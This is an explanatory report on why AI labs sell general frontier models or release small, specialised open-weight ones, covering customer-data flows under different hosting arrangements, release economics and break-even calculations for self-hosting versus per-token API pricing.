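# Small open-weight specialised models and general frontier models as commercial strategies for AI labs

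## What the models are and where a customer's data goes

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Businesses use these programs to answer customers, draft contracts, write software and sort records. The best known are frontier models, the most capable general models of their time. Their makers mostly keep them on their own servers and charge for each use. Other developers publish models that customers can download and run, train models for a single trade, or build models small enough to fit on one machine, and some do all three.

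Some labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, sell access to their models. Customers send text to the lab's servers through a paid interface called an API. Other labs, such as the Chinese startup Moonshot AI, release a model's weights, the trained numbers inside it, so that anyone can run a copy. Application companies sell finished products to people who may never choose a model. Intercom, which later renamed itself Fin after its main product, sells an automated agent that answers other companies' customers, and Harvey sells software to law firms.

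Firms move between these roles. Harvey spent years routing its customers' work through models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google before it trained its own model, Tenet, on top of one of Moonshot's, according to The Next Web's *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here*. Intercom ran Fin's main answering step on OpenAI's GPT models and then on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.0. In March 2026 it switched nearly all English chat and email conversations to its own model, Apex, according to Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex*, though it remained a heavy customer of Anthropic for other parts of the product and for writing code. The next month it became a seller of access too, when it began selling its models to outside developers, according to Intercom's *Never stop disrupting yourself; introducing the Fin API platform*. The business software company Salesforce (2026) completed its purchase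 of Fin on 10 September.

### Small, specialised and open-weight

"Small" describes how much hardware a model needs, "specialised" describes what its developer trained it to do, and "open-weight" describes who may have a copy. People often use the three words as if they came as a set. VentureBeat, a technology news site, introduced Apex as "a small, purpose-built AI model", but the same article carried Intercom's confirmation that Apex is "in the size of hundreds of billions of parameters", which is not small by any usual standard.

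Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count largely determines how much memory a model needs. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), Belcak and colleagues at Nvidia call a model small if it fits on a common consumer device and runs fast enough there to serve one user. This definition sets no parameter limit, so the size that counts as small grows as devices improve. As of 2025, the researchers were comfortable counting most models under 10 billion parameters as small. The term is also commonly used more loosely, for models of up to about 40 billion parameters.

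Models of around 30 billion parameters fall between the two lines, and the hardware they need depends on how far they are compressed. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni-30B-A3B-Reasoning-FP8*, a catalogue page for an open model with 31 billion parameters, lists three minimum set-ups. At 16 bits per parameter the model needs one H100, a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. At 8 bits it needs one 48-gigabyte L40S, and at 4 bits it runs on one RTX 5090, a graphics card for gamers. The parameters take up 62 gigabytes at 16 bits and about 16 gigabytes at 4 bits. Compression can therefore bring a model within the consumer line without removing any parameters, usually with some loss of accuracy. A company that serves many users from one server has little reason to care whether the model fits on a laptop, so the looser line is more useful to it, because that line marks roughly what one accelerator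 chip can run.

A specialised model is an existing model that a developer has trained further on one kind of task until it does that task better than before. Fin now runs nine such models in sequence, each for one stage of a support conversation. One detects the customer's language, another summarises the customer's problem, others find and rank help articles, and Apex writes the answer. A separate model decides whether to hand the conversation to a person. The summariser has 14 billion parameters, a small fraction of Apex's count, so Fin uses both small and very large specialised models. Harvey also has both. It built Tenet on Moonshot's very large Kimi K3, and with its partner Engram it trained a 27-billion-parameter model to search a law firm's past work.

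A low price does not mean that a model is specialised. GPT-6 Luna is a general model, and Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, reported that it costs ten cents per million input tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* describes the previous version as a tier for cost-sensitive, high-volume work of any kind.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters for others to download, run and modify, but need not publish the training data, source code or methods (Gillin, 2026, *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*). Licences vary, and some restrict commercial use. Published models range from under 1 billion parameters to nearly 3 trillion, so an open-weight model is not necessarily small. A model built on an open-weight model need not be open-weight itself. Intercom says that it built Apex on an open-weight model, but it will not name that model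 and has not released Apex's own weights. According to Bartlett (2026), in *Mistral's new voice model stays on Mistral's servers*, Microsoft built Decision-1 from an open 9-billion-parameter model in Alibaba's Qwen series and offers it only as a cloud service.

Bartlett found no public download for Voxtral 3, a speech model from the French lab Mistral, though every earlier Voxtral had one. According to Mistral's *Voxtral 3*, customers can use the model through an API on European servers or deploy it themselves. Both can be true if Mistral supplies copies under private contracts. A customer could then run the model in its own building even though it isn't open-weight.

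Salesforce Sovereign Intelligence's *SOV-Omni-1-Mini* has all three properties, which puts it at the opposite end from Apex. It has 31 billion parameters, takes in speech and text, and can call other software, which suits it to telephone agents. Its Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use and modification.

| Product | Small? | Specialised? | Open-weight? | How a customer gets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
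| Fin Apex (Intercom, now part of Salesforce) | No, hundreds of billions of parameters | Yes, customer support | No, though its base model is | Inside Fin, or through an API |
| Tenet (Harvey) | No, built on Kimi K3 | Yes, long legal tasks | No, though its base model is | Research preview |
| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | Undisclosed | No | No | OpenAI's API |
| SOV-Omni-1-Mini (Salesforce) | Yes, 31 billion | Yes, voice agents | Yes, Apache 2.0 | Download |
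| Decision-1 (Microsoft) | Yes, from a 9-billion base | Yes, decision tasks | No, though its base model is | Cloud service |
| Voxtral 3 (Mistral) | Undisclosed | Yes, speech | No public download | Mistral's API, or self-deployment |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | No | No | Yes | Download |

### Post-training, tokens and prices

Post-training turns a general base model into a specialised one. The developer can supply examples of good answers and adjust the parameters until similar answers become more likely, or it can use rewards, as Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* describes. Harvey assembled about 1,750 practice tasks, each with a client's documents, a request of around fifty words written as a law partner would write it, and a marking scheme with an average of fifty pass-or-fail points. The model worked through the documents and wrote a piece of legal work, and a second model marked it. The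 reward rose with the share of points passed and the number of legal issues solved, with a bonus for a perfect score. For each task the training software compared eight attempts and adjusted the parameters to make the better ones more likely. Harvey trained only a small set of additional parameters that modify Kimi K3's original ones, but this still occupied about 150 Nvidia B300 chips for two months.

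Harvey trained on synthetic, public and expert-written material and used no customer data. Intercom trains on logs of real conversations between Fin and its clients' customers, after removing details that identify people or companies.

Models handle text in tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. A 120-word complaint is roughly 160 tokens, but the request that reaches the model is much longer because the support software adds standing instructions, relevant help articles and often the customer's order history. A model does not retain anything between requests, so the software normally resends the whole conversation at every turn. This raises the bill, and a home address in the first message is sent to the model again with each later message.

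Providers charge per million tokens, at a higher rate for the text a model writes than for the text it receives. OpenAI charges a lower rate for cached input, which is text it has recently processed and can reuse, such as standing instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists $10 per million input tokens, $1 for cached input and $50 for output. On Astra, a support reply with 4,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens costs 5.5 cents, of which 4 cents is for input and 1.5 cents for output. If 3,000 of the input tokens are already cached, the total falls to 2.8 cents. On GPT-6 Luna, at $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output, the uncached reply costs about a twentieth of a cent. Token counts matter as much as rates, which is why Harvey's training also favoured attempts that used fewer tokens for the same quality. Buyers of finished products may not pay by the token. Intercom, for example, charges its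 clients $0.99 for each conversation that Fin resolves and covers the computing costs itself.

### One support ticket, four arrangements

Suppose a customer writes to an online furniture shop, gives her name and address, and disputes a charge on her card. Her message first goes to the shop's help-desk software, where support staff can open it. If an outside vendor hosts the help desk, that vendor also stores a copy. The software then builds a request for the model. The shop can best remove the card number, or the name and address, at this step, before a model receives the text. What happens to the text next depends on where the model runs.

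**Provider API.** Encryption protects the request on its way to the lab, but the lab's server has to decrypt it before the model can process it. The lab can then keep the request and the reply in its logs for as long as its terms allow, and authorised employees may open them to trace a fault or investigate abuse. Both the shop and the lab now have the woman's address and the details of her dispute.

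If the shop uses an application company, that company also holds the customer's data. With Fin, for example, Intercom receives the conversation and may pass some of the text to Anthropic, whose models it still used for parts of the product in March 2026. Intercom may also use the conversation for training. According to *AI model training and fine-tuning* (Doyle, 2025), it excludes conversations with human agents, trial accounts, clients whose data it hosts in the EU or Australia, and clients that have signed the agreement American law requires for health data. Any other client can opt out, but the woman who wrote the message has no direct part in that choice.

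Under an **API with no-retention terms**, the ticket follows the same route to the same machines. The lab still decrypts it and holds it in memory while the model works, but promises to discard the request and the reply afterwards. That leaves less data for a curious employee or an intruder to read, or for a court to order the lab to hand over. The shop cannot inspect the lab's servers, so it relies on the contract and any audits. It also needs to check the contract's exceptions, since a provider may still keep text that its abuse filters flag. The promise binds only the lab, so the help-desk vendor and any application company in between keep their copies under their own terms.

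In a **private cloud**, the shop rents machines in its own isolated account at a cloud company and runs a model there, usually an open-weight one. The lab that trained the model receives none of the shop's data. The shop's administrators decide what to log and who can read the logs. The cloud company still operates the hardware, so the shop relies on contracts and access controls, rather than physical separation, to keep the company's staff away from the text.

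Who receives a customer's ticket depends on whose cloud account the model runs in. Doyle states that Intercom trains and hosts its custom models inside its own infrastructure at Amazon's cloud service. For Intercom this is a private cloud, but the furniture shop is still sending its ticket to an outside vendor, even though Apex is built on an open-weight model. The shop would also be sending its ticket to an outside vendor if it used a company such as Fireworks, Together AI or Baseten, which run open-weight models for others. Falconer (2026), an executive at the data software company Confluent, recommends these hosts to most businesses in *Open-weight AI models are getting cheaper and better*, as a way to get the cost and control benefits without the work of running the machines. They do give a business control over which model it uses and how it behaves, but they receive the ticket just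 as any provider API would, so the shop has to ask them the same questions about logs.

In an on-premise deployment, the shop runs the model on its own hardware and the request never leaves its network, so no lab, cloud company or host can read it. The shop's staff, contractors with access and anyone who breaks in still can, and copies remain wherever the shop's software writes its logs. Small size matters most here. A 31-billion-parameter model needs one chip, and Bartlett describes H2O's open 4-billion-parameter model, which fits in a 4.48-gigabyte file, whereas few shops could run Kimi K3 themselves. Specialisation doesn't affect who can read the request, but it may determine whether a model that small answers well enough to use.

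Keeping the text in-house also gives the customer more work. Falconer points out that the vendor of a closed model has already done the important safety work, while a customer using an open model needs its own team to do it, along with managing the chips and keeping the service fast under load. Even then, an agent looking up the disputed charge has to query the shop's payment processor, an outside company that already holds the woman's card details.

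## Economic reasoning: why a developer would release a small or narrow model

A developer that publishes a model's weights has already paid to train it, and gives up the simplest way to charge for it because anyone can then run a copy. Alibaba, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI have all released weights anyway, so they must expect to gain in some other way. Harvey and Intercom face a related choice. They keep their specialised weights private, but they pay for training when they could keep renting a frontier model.

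### What a developer can gain

One motive is to sell something that customers use alongside the model. Economists call such a product a complement, and demand for it usually rises when the thing it goes with gets cheaper. Nvidia gives away its Nemotron models and sells the chips that run them. Alibaba releases its Qwen models and charges companies to host and run them on its cloud (Xu, Wang and colleagues, *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, 2025). Google designed TensorFlow, its free software for building AI, to work easily with its own TPU chips, which are central to its cloud business, according to *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025). Support contracts are also complements. A bank that downloads a model gets no promise that it will work and has nobody to hold liable if it fails, so the bank may pay for a contract that provides both.

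A developer that releases a model to sell a complement makes money only if the customer buys the complement from that developer. Alibaba earns nothing from a Qwen user who rents machines from Amazon. But Nvidia is likely to earn something whoever hosts the model, because it is the main supplier of AI chips.

Releasing a model's weights can also reach buyers who cannot use an API because a law, a contract or their own security rules forbid it. They never bought tokens, so serving them doesn't reduce the developer's API income. Marco Taboga, an economist at Italy's central bank, thinks this group is important but small, because few organisations have the chips, the machine-learning staff and the testing and monitoring tools to turn a file of weights into a working service (*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, 2026). He bases this on the history of open-source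 software and did not count these buyers. A small model should enlarge the group, since it needs fewer chips and fewer people to maintain them.

Arcee.ai, a startup that builds small models, says it spoke to more than 150 organisations while planning AFM-4.5B, a model with 4.5 billion parameters. According to VentureBeat, many of them found the leading labs' models too expensive and too hard to adapt, while the existing small open models raised worries about licences, the origin of the training data and geopolitical risk. Arcee sells a product that addresses these complaints, so it has a commercial interest in describing customer demand this way.

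A company can release a model to limit what a rival charges. If customers can download a model as good as the rival's, competing hosts push the price of using it down towards the cost of renting chips, and the rival cannot charge much more. Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2025), in *Old Moats for New Models*, suggest that the best hope for open AI may be a technology giant that uses openness as a weapon against other incumbents. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, finds a similar pressure in a mathematical model, where the owner of a closed AI model charges less than would maximise this year's income because every customer it prices out will use the open rival and help to improve it.

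DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025, shows that pressure on prices can be strong but brief. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026), reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, cost 18.8 times as much as other models at the end of 2024. R1 then launched at $0.55 per million input tokens, against $15 for OpenAI's o1, and for one quarter reasoning models were cheaper than other models. By the next quarter they were more expensive again, at 23.4 times the price. Du's price history has only 62 records over six years, so one model can greatly change a quarter's figure.

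A release may also hurt firms other than its intended targets. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, shares in Zhipu AI and MiniMax, two Chinese labs that depend on selling their models, fell by 35.1% and 17.1% in two days. Alibaba, which also builds models but has cloud and shopping businesses, lost 0.7%. Taboga takes this as a sign that a release hurts firms without complementary businesses, but he treats the figures as only descriptive because a chip sell-off and war news moved markets on the same days.

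Another motive is to attract outside developers, whose work can improve the next model. Habibi compared the GitHub activity of about 6,400 language-model researchers with that of 4,800 programmers on unrelated projects. After Meta released LLaMA in February 2023, the researchers' activity rose by 40% to 140% relative to the programmers', depending on the method. He had no record of who used LLaMA, and the field was unusually busy that spring, so he does not firmly claim that the release caused the increase.

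The developer benefits only if some of that activity comes back to it. In the economic model that Xu and colleagues built, a company that adapts a lab's AI model learns its quirks, so staying is cheaper than leaving. But the tools the lab publishes also make a rival's model easier to adopt, so the lab sets its fee and its openness together. If customers learn little, it opens everything, charges a high fee and lets them leave later. If they learn somewhat more, it holds back some openness to keep them. If they learn a great deal, it can charge a low fee and open up again, because their experience keeps them. The analysis covers one customer firm, one rival and no independent hosts, so it fits a lab that licenses its model better than one that posts its weights for anyone to download.

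Reputation may also help with recruitment, since many researchers want other people to use their work. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) assume in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* that reputation is the developer's only reward for a fully open model. Neither they nor Habibi measured hiring.

Some companies build narrow models because they cannot afford to build large general ones. Taboga cites estimates from Stanford's AI Index that computing cost about $79 million for GPT-4 and about $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Specialising an existing model can cost far less. DeepSeek reported spending about $294,000 on computing for the reward-based training that helped turn its base model into R1, after spending about $5.6 million on the base model. Both figures exclude earlier research, and later analysts have doubted DeepSeek's accounts of its costs.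 The research firm Forrester reports that the data company Databricks stopped work on its general model, DBRX, because it cost too much, that the software company ServiceNow stopped updating its own model, and that the Canadian lab Cohere is moving towards narrower models. This pattern matches Habibi's economic model, which predicts that as free models improve, only large firms will still profit from building new general ones.

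A company that specialises other developers' models depends on those developers to keep releasing good ones, and they may not. Dotan (2026) reported in June that Meta had pulled back from its open strategy, and that startups around the world had made Chinese models such as Qwen and Kimi their default starting point.

### When release pays

Most of these motives can be reduced to one comparison. Suppose a developer earns a yearly profit of M from selling API access to a model. After release, customers who account for a share s of that profit leave to run the free copy themselves or use a cheaper host. If complements bring in new profit of C, release is profitable when C is greater than s × M. The developer also has to count the profit it loses on its other models, because a good free small model may replace some use of an expensive one. The figures below are invented, in millions of dollars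 a year.

| Invented case | New profit from complements | API profit lost on the released model | Profit lost on other models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cloud company releases a small model | 20 | 12 (60% of 20) | 0 | Gain of 8 |
| A frontier lab releases its best model | 200 | 800 (40% of 2,000) | 0 | Loss of 600 |
| The same lab releases a small model and loses 1% of its best model's profit | 30 | 5 | 20 | Gain of 5 |
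| The same lab releases a small model and loses 2% of its best model's profit | 30 | 5 | 40 | Loss of 15 |

The cloud company gains overall because it earned little from selling access to models and has machines to rent. The lab would gain from releasing its best model only if it kept more than 90% of its API profit. The decision is close for its small model, and the lab cannot know in advance whether it would lose 1% or 2% of its main business to that model. The lab therefore has a reason to release a model well below its best.

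Labs tend to release their weaker models openly and keep their stronger ones closed. Habibi found that a ten-point lead over the best open model, on a hundred-point knowledge test, was associated with a drop of 10 to 11 percentage points in the chance that the developer would open the new model. In his theory, a firm opens a model only if its lead is below a threshold. Qiu and colleagues reach the same result with a different argument and cite Google, which releases weaker open models alongside stronger closed ones. OpenAI does the same with its open gpt-oss models and hosted frontier systems, and the smaller gpt-oss model needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026).

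Firm size also affects the incentive to release a model, and mid-sized firms have the most reason to do so. Habibi measures size as the firm's share of all products that could use a language model. A firm with few such products gains little when outsiders improve its model and would rather have the licence income, while a firm that owns most of them has little need for outsiders' improvements.

Meta's history fits the idea that developers release weights when they have little API profit to lose. In 2024 it said that selling access to models was not its business, so it had almost no such profit at risk. In April 2026 it introduced Muse Spark through its own apps and an API, without downloadable weights. By then Meta had access to sell, though the timing alone does not show that this was why it withheld the weights.

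The share of customers who leave is the hardest number to guess. Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many providers. According to MIT Sloan's account of the study, closed models handled nearly 80% of the tokens there, although open ones cost 87% less to run. Those data come from 2025, and open models have since taken much more of OpenRouter's traffic, so the customer inertia a developer counts on may be temporary.

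The comparison also changes if release brings profit in later years. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, tried to measure this using 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI. They counted how many new models outside developers built on each one, scored its openness, and asked what income would justify the owners' choices. Immediate benefits covered less than half the cost of openness. Only Qwen showed a clear short-run return, which makes sense because its owner sells cloud hosting. Jamison and Yu attribute the rest to future value, arguing that outside developers' work improves the next model, which then attracts more users.

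There are two reasons to be cautious about this estimate. Jamison and Yu assumed that owners choose openness to maximise profit, so their method would also count a release made for other reasons, or by mistake, as future value. They also had to fix the income per adopter at 2.5 to estimate the costs, but the next step of the procedure produced an income of 0.03, and repeating the steps did not lead to a stable answer.

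Their finding about adoption is easier to trust and is directly relevant to small models. Greater openness was associated with more adoption for the typical model in their sample, but the effect shrank as models became more capable and turned negative for the strongest. They suggest that many developers can run and adapt a modest model on their own machines but have to go back to a cloud provider for a very capable one. Openness therefore increases adoption most for the models that cost the developer least to give away.

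### The problem of rival hosts

The main objection to releasing weights is that anyone may host them. A rival host paid nothing for the training, so it can charge just enough to cover its chips and electricity plus a small margin. A maker that needs to recover its training costs cannot match that price. The problem is worst when hosting is the complement that the maker hoped to sell.

A restrictive licence is one way to stop a large host from taking a model and undercutting its developer. Arcee lets companies with less than $1.75 million in annual revenue use AFM-4.5B for free, while larger ones need a commercial licence. The restriction also puts off some of the developers a release is meant to attract. Meta released the first LLaMA for non-commercial use only, and loosened the terms with Llama 2 five months later.

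A developer can also delay publishing a model's weights, as Arcee did when it sold AFM-4.5B under commercial terms for about a month before posting the weights for small companies. In Habibi's model, waiting is valuable because the owner of a closed model can open it later but cannot recall published weights. Falling prices also mean that a developer gives up less revenue if it publishes later. Du estimates that prices in the cheapest tier of models halve about every 1.1 years, so after a year a developer in that tier could charge only about half as much. The estimate is rough, since the fitted curve explains only about a fifth of the variation in those prices.

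The remaining defence is to sell what the weights do not contain, such as tuning for a customer's task, fast hosting or a service guarantee. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* notes that the large firms' own platforms often include optimisations that smaller hosts cannot copy. This defence works only for a maker with enough computing capacity. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers within days of announcing Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its capacity. Once a model's weights are public, any host with spare chips can serve customers its maker turns away.

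Intercom and Harvey avoid the problem altogether, because their tuned versions are private and no outside host has anything to copy.

### The argument that small models suit agents

These motives explain why a developer would supply small models, but buyers also have to want them. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, by Belcak and colleagues, argues that buyers should want them for agents. An agent is software that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, often by calling other programs. The paper argues that small models are capable enough for most of these steps, suit them better than large models do, and cost less.

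"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" lists seven families of small models that match larger ones on tests of common sense, coding, following instructions or calling software tools. Salesforce's 8-billion-parameter xLAM-2, for example, beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling tools. An agent needs only a few of these skills, because its designers use long instructions to restrict the model to a narrow job. But several of the comparisons are with older models. Hugging Face's SmolLM2 matched 70-billion-parameter models from two years earlier, which doesn't show how it compares with large models released at the same time.

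The argument that small models suit agents rests on how agents work. A program reads most of what the model writes, so a reply in the wrong format can break the next step. A developer can train a small model to use only one format. Each step can call a different model, so a company can switch to small models one step at a time and keep a large model for open-ended conversation. The company can also train small models on the agent's logs. Belcak and colleagues outline a procedure in which it records the agent's calls, removes personal details, groups similar requests and trains a small model on each group. They estimate that 10,000 to 100,000 examples are enough.

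"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" estimates that serving a 7-billion-parameter model takes between a tenth and a thirtieth of the time, energy and computation needed to serve a model with 70 to 175 billion parameters. Fine-tuning a small model takes a few GPU-hours, so a company can fix a fault overnight.

The paper then answers three opposing views. The most common is that a large model will always beat a small one of the same generation, even on a narrow task, because scaling studies show that ability rises with size. The paper replies that those studies keep the model's design fixed, whereas small models benefit from designs of their own. It adds that a company can train a small model for the task, or let it reason for longer at little expense. Critics also argue that large models may represent meaning better across languages and subjects. The paper answers that a well-designed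 agent breaks its work into steps too simple for this to matter.

The reply about training is weaker than it looks, because a company can also train a large model for the task. Harvey and Intercom both did so with base models far too big to count as small, so their choice supports specialisation much more than small size.

Another opposing view is that central hosting will stay cheaper. A provider with thousands of customers can keep its machines busy, while a company running its own specialised model may leave a chip idle at night and must pay staff to maintain the system. Belcak and colleagues call this view "valid" and write that "the jury is still out", though they hope that better scheduling software and falling set-up costs will favour small models. If a small model costs a twentieth as much per token on a fully busy machine, the saving disappears once the company's machine is only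 a twentieth as busy as the provider's. Their concession that the question is open contradicts their premise that small models are "necessarily" cheaper.

The last opposing view is that agents built on either kind of model could work equally well, and that large models have a head start. The authors accept that this may be true. They say small models are held back by $57 billion of investment in central hosting, tests that reward general ability and a lack of publicity, and they give no date for overcoming these obstacles.

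Nvidia employees wrote the paper, although a footnote describes the views as their own. Two of the seven model families it cites are Nvidia's, and it gives Nvidia's Dynamo software as a reason hosting small models will get easier. Nvidia also sells chips to the frontier labs, so it doesn't depend on small models succeeding. But it would gain if thousands of companies bought their own hardware, which is a reason to be careful with the paper's confident premise about cost.

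### The disruption argument and the labs' cheap models

Eoghan McCabe, Intercom's chief executive, argued in Fin's *The age of vertical models is here* (March 2026) that general models are now more intelligent than customer service requires. Because open-weight models are good enough to serve as a base, he wrote, the advantage moves to whoever can train them further on the right data. He predicted that customers in a narrow market will then prefer a model that is quicker, cheaper and better at the qualities their work needs, such as judgement and a pleasant manner.

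McCabe drew on the theory of disruption developed by the Harvard professor Clayton Christensen. In that theory, an established firm keeps improving its product until it exceeds what many customers need, and a newcomer sells them something simpler and cheaper. The established firm ignores the newcomer because the profits are low, and by the time the newcomer has improved enough to take the better customers, it is too late to respond. McCabe concluded that the labs could avoid this only by building cheaper specialised models themselves, which would require acquiring the test data for each trade, or the companies that hold it.

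He wrote this while announcing Apex and had an obvious interest in the conclusion. He also said he was still very bullish on the labs.

The labs that sell frontier models also sell cheap ones. OpenAI offers Sol, Terra and Luna, and Anthropic offers a range from Fable down to Haiku, so, as Taboga argues, a rival that matches one model does not displace the rest. Luna is already so cheap that a newcomer has little room to win on price alone. Du found that prices fell quickly among cheap models but showed almost no steady trend among flagships, as one would expect if labs compete hard at the low end and protect prices at the top. Part of this contrast comes from his method, which counted a model as a flagship if it cost more than $5 per million input tokens, so a flagship whose price fell to $5 or less would leave the group.

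Over-serving also varies by market. Nathan Lambert argued in the newsletter Interconnects in June 2026 that coding was the first large market where buyers would keep paying a substantial premium for more intelligent models. He also expected labs to delay API access to their best models, to save capacity and stop competitors from copying them. If he is right, application companies will have a stronger reason to train their own models, because they will not be able to rent the best ones on release.

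Cheap general models therefore counter McCabe's argument about price, but not his argument about data. A lab can make Luna cheaper, but it does not have Intercom's records of which replies solved customers' problems. McCabe expected companies that own such data to become acquisition targets, as Fin did when Salesforce bought it. The threat that companies like Fin pose to a lab depends on how much better their data makes a model at the job.

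## Cost calculations: running a model yourself or paying per token

An API charges for every token and costs nothing when no one uses it. A company that runs its own model pays the same for the machine whether it is busy or idle, and each extra reply adds only a little electricity. Self-hosting is therefore cheaper only above some level of traffic, which depends on which model the company would otherwise pay for.

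### The break-even formula

Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, reduced the comparison to a short formula. Let H be the price of the graphics cards, E the monthly cost of electricity, and F the monthly API fees that the company no longer pays. The company gets its money back after

H ÷ (F − E) months.

Multiplying the machine's speed by its working hours gives a number of tokens. F is what that many tokens would cost at the API's rates, with a third counted as input and two thirds as output.

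One of the paper's cases is Alibaba's Qwen3-30B running on a single $2,000 RTX 5090. The paper assumes the card handles 180 tokens a second, or 114 million tokens a month. GPT-5 then cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The 38 million input tokens would have cost $47.50 and the 76 million output tokens $760, so F is about $808. Subtracting about $15 for electricity leaves a saving of $793 a month, which covers the price of the card in 2.5 months. However, the paper also assumes 160 working hours a month, and 114 million tokens would take 176 hours. With 160 hours, the break-even time is 2.8 months.

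Small models do well in this calculation mainly because they fit on a gaming card. Pan and colleagues put the speed of an A100, a $15,000 data-centre chip, at only 190 tokens a second when it runs a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. That set-up takes 17.8 months to break even against paying for GPT-5. Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, needs sixteen A100s and takes almost six years.

The formula leaves out most costs other than the card, including the rest of the computer, which H excludes, and pay for staff to maintain it. Pan and colleagues list both kinds of cost earlier in the paper and name staffing as future work. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (Peng, Lin and Lee, 2026) puts the monthly cost of an operations engineer in Taiwan at about $3,125. If the model takes up a tenth of that engineer's time, and the rest of the computer costs as much as the card, the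 break-even time rises from 2.5 months to roughly 8.

The formula also assumes that the company uses every token the card can produce in working hours. Pan and colleagues recommend small models to businesses that use fewer than 10 million tokens a month, and tell them that they can break even within three months. But that result depends on using 114 million tokens a month. A business that uses 10 million saves $71 a month in fees, so the card takes 29 months to pay for itself.

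The API price matters even more. At GPT-6 Luna's September 2026 rates of $0.10 for input and $0.50 for output, the same 114 million tokens would cost about $42, made up of $3.80 for input and $38 for output. After electricity, the card saves less than $27 a month, so it takes about six years to recover the $2,000. A tenth of the Taiwanese engineer's time would cost seven times the fees avoided. The table applies the formula to three OpenAI models, on the generous assumption that the electricity bill falls in proportion to use.

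| API model replaced | Price per million tokens, input and output | Fees avoided at 114 million tokens a month | Break-even at 114 million | Break-even at 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 and $50 | $4,180 | 15 days | 5.5 months |
| GPT-5 | $1.25 and $10 | $808 | 2.5 months | 29 months |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 and $0.50 | $42 | 6 years | More than 70 years |

A 30-billion-parameter model would be a poor substitute for Astra on difficult tasks, so the top row mostly shows how the choice of comparison can flatter the small model. Luna is a better comparison for the simple, repetitive jobs that companies give to small models.

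### Support traffic is mostly input

Pan and colleagues describe two output tokens for each input token as typical of real workloads. Customer support is very different, because a long request usually produces a short reply. Zhao, Wang and colleagues at Airbnb (2026) report in *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* that each call to the main model in the company's support assistant involves about 8,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens, or forty input tokens for each output token.

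If the card's 114 million tokens arrived in that ratio, they would cost about $167 on GPT-5 and about $12.50 on Luna. Luna would cost less than the card's electricity, so the card would never pay for itself. But this comparison underestimates the card's capacity, because a chip reads a prompt much faster than it writes a reply and could process far more than 114 million tokens if most of them were input.

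A cost comparison is safer if it starts from the number of calls a company needs. Suppose a shop handles 10,000 support conversations a month, each with four calls of Airbnb's size. GPT-5 would cost $480 a month and Luna $36, before any discount for cached input. The $2,000 card would pay for itself in a little over four months if it replaced GPT-5, but would take eight years if it replaced Luna.

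The card could handle this load of one call every 16 seconds during working hours. Knoop and Holtmann (2026), in *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, ran Google's Gemma 3 27B on an RTX 5090 with prompts of 8,192 tokens and generated 112 tokens a second. With replies of at most 512 tokens, that is at least one reply every five seconds. The shop has too few customers to keep the card busy.

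### What an idle machine costs

Belcak and colleagues left open whether a company could keep its own machine busy enough to benefit from a small model. Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, measured how much this matters. The main experiment ran Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model with 46.7 billion parameters, on a cloud machine with two H100 chips, rented at $13.96 an hour. Each request had a 512-token prompt and asked for a 256-token reply. Only the request rate changed between runs, from one to 200 a second.

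A million output tokens cost $15.25 at one request a second and $0.87 at 25 requests a second, which was full load. The cost per million tokens is the machine's hourly price divided by the number of tokens it generates in an hour, times a million. The machine generated 4,454 tokens a second at full load but only about 254 at one request a second, because it had no more requests to process. Utilisation at the lower rate was therefore about 6%, and dividing $0.87 by that share gives roughly $15.

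A busy chip can produce so many more tokens because it works on many replies at once. Producing the next token requires reading the model's parameters from memory, and one read can serve every reply in progress. At one request a second, few replies share each read. In Patil's test of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, a reply took less than two seconds at that rate, so the chip had fewer than two replies in progress on average. The usual monitoring software can miss this because it counts a chip as busy whenever any program is running on it. A company's dashboard can therefore show high GPU use while the company pays seventeen times the full-load price for each token.

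Patil checked more than fifteen public cost calculators and found that most either ask the user to guess utilisation or assume it is 100%. Patil also criticises Pan and colleagues for assuming full utilisation.

The $0.87 figure is hard to reach in a service where users are waiting for responses. At 25 requests a second, customers request 6,400 tokens a second, more than the machine can generate, so a queue builds up. Patil then required that, in 99 of 100 requests, the first token appear within 0.3 seconds and each later token within 0.05 seconds. The cheapest tested rate at which Mixtral met those limits was ten requests a second, which cost $1.67 per million output tokens, almost twice the full-load cost.

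Retrieved documents raise the cost at busy times as well. At 25 requests a second, a million output tokens cost 2.4 to 2.7 times as much with prompts of 4,096 tokens and replies of 1,024 as they did with short prompts. Reusing the opening text that many prompts share cut the cost by about a fifth at heavy load but made almost no difference at light load, when the chip had spare capacity.

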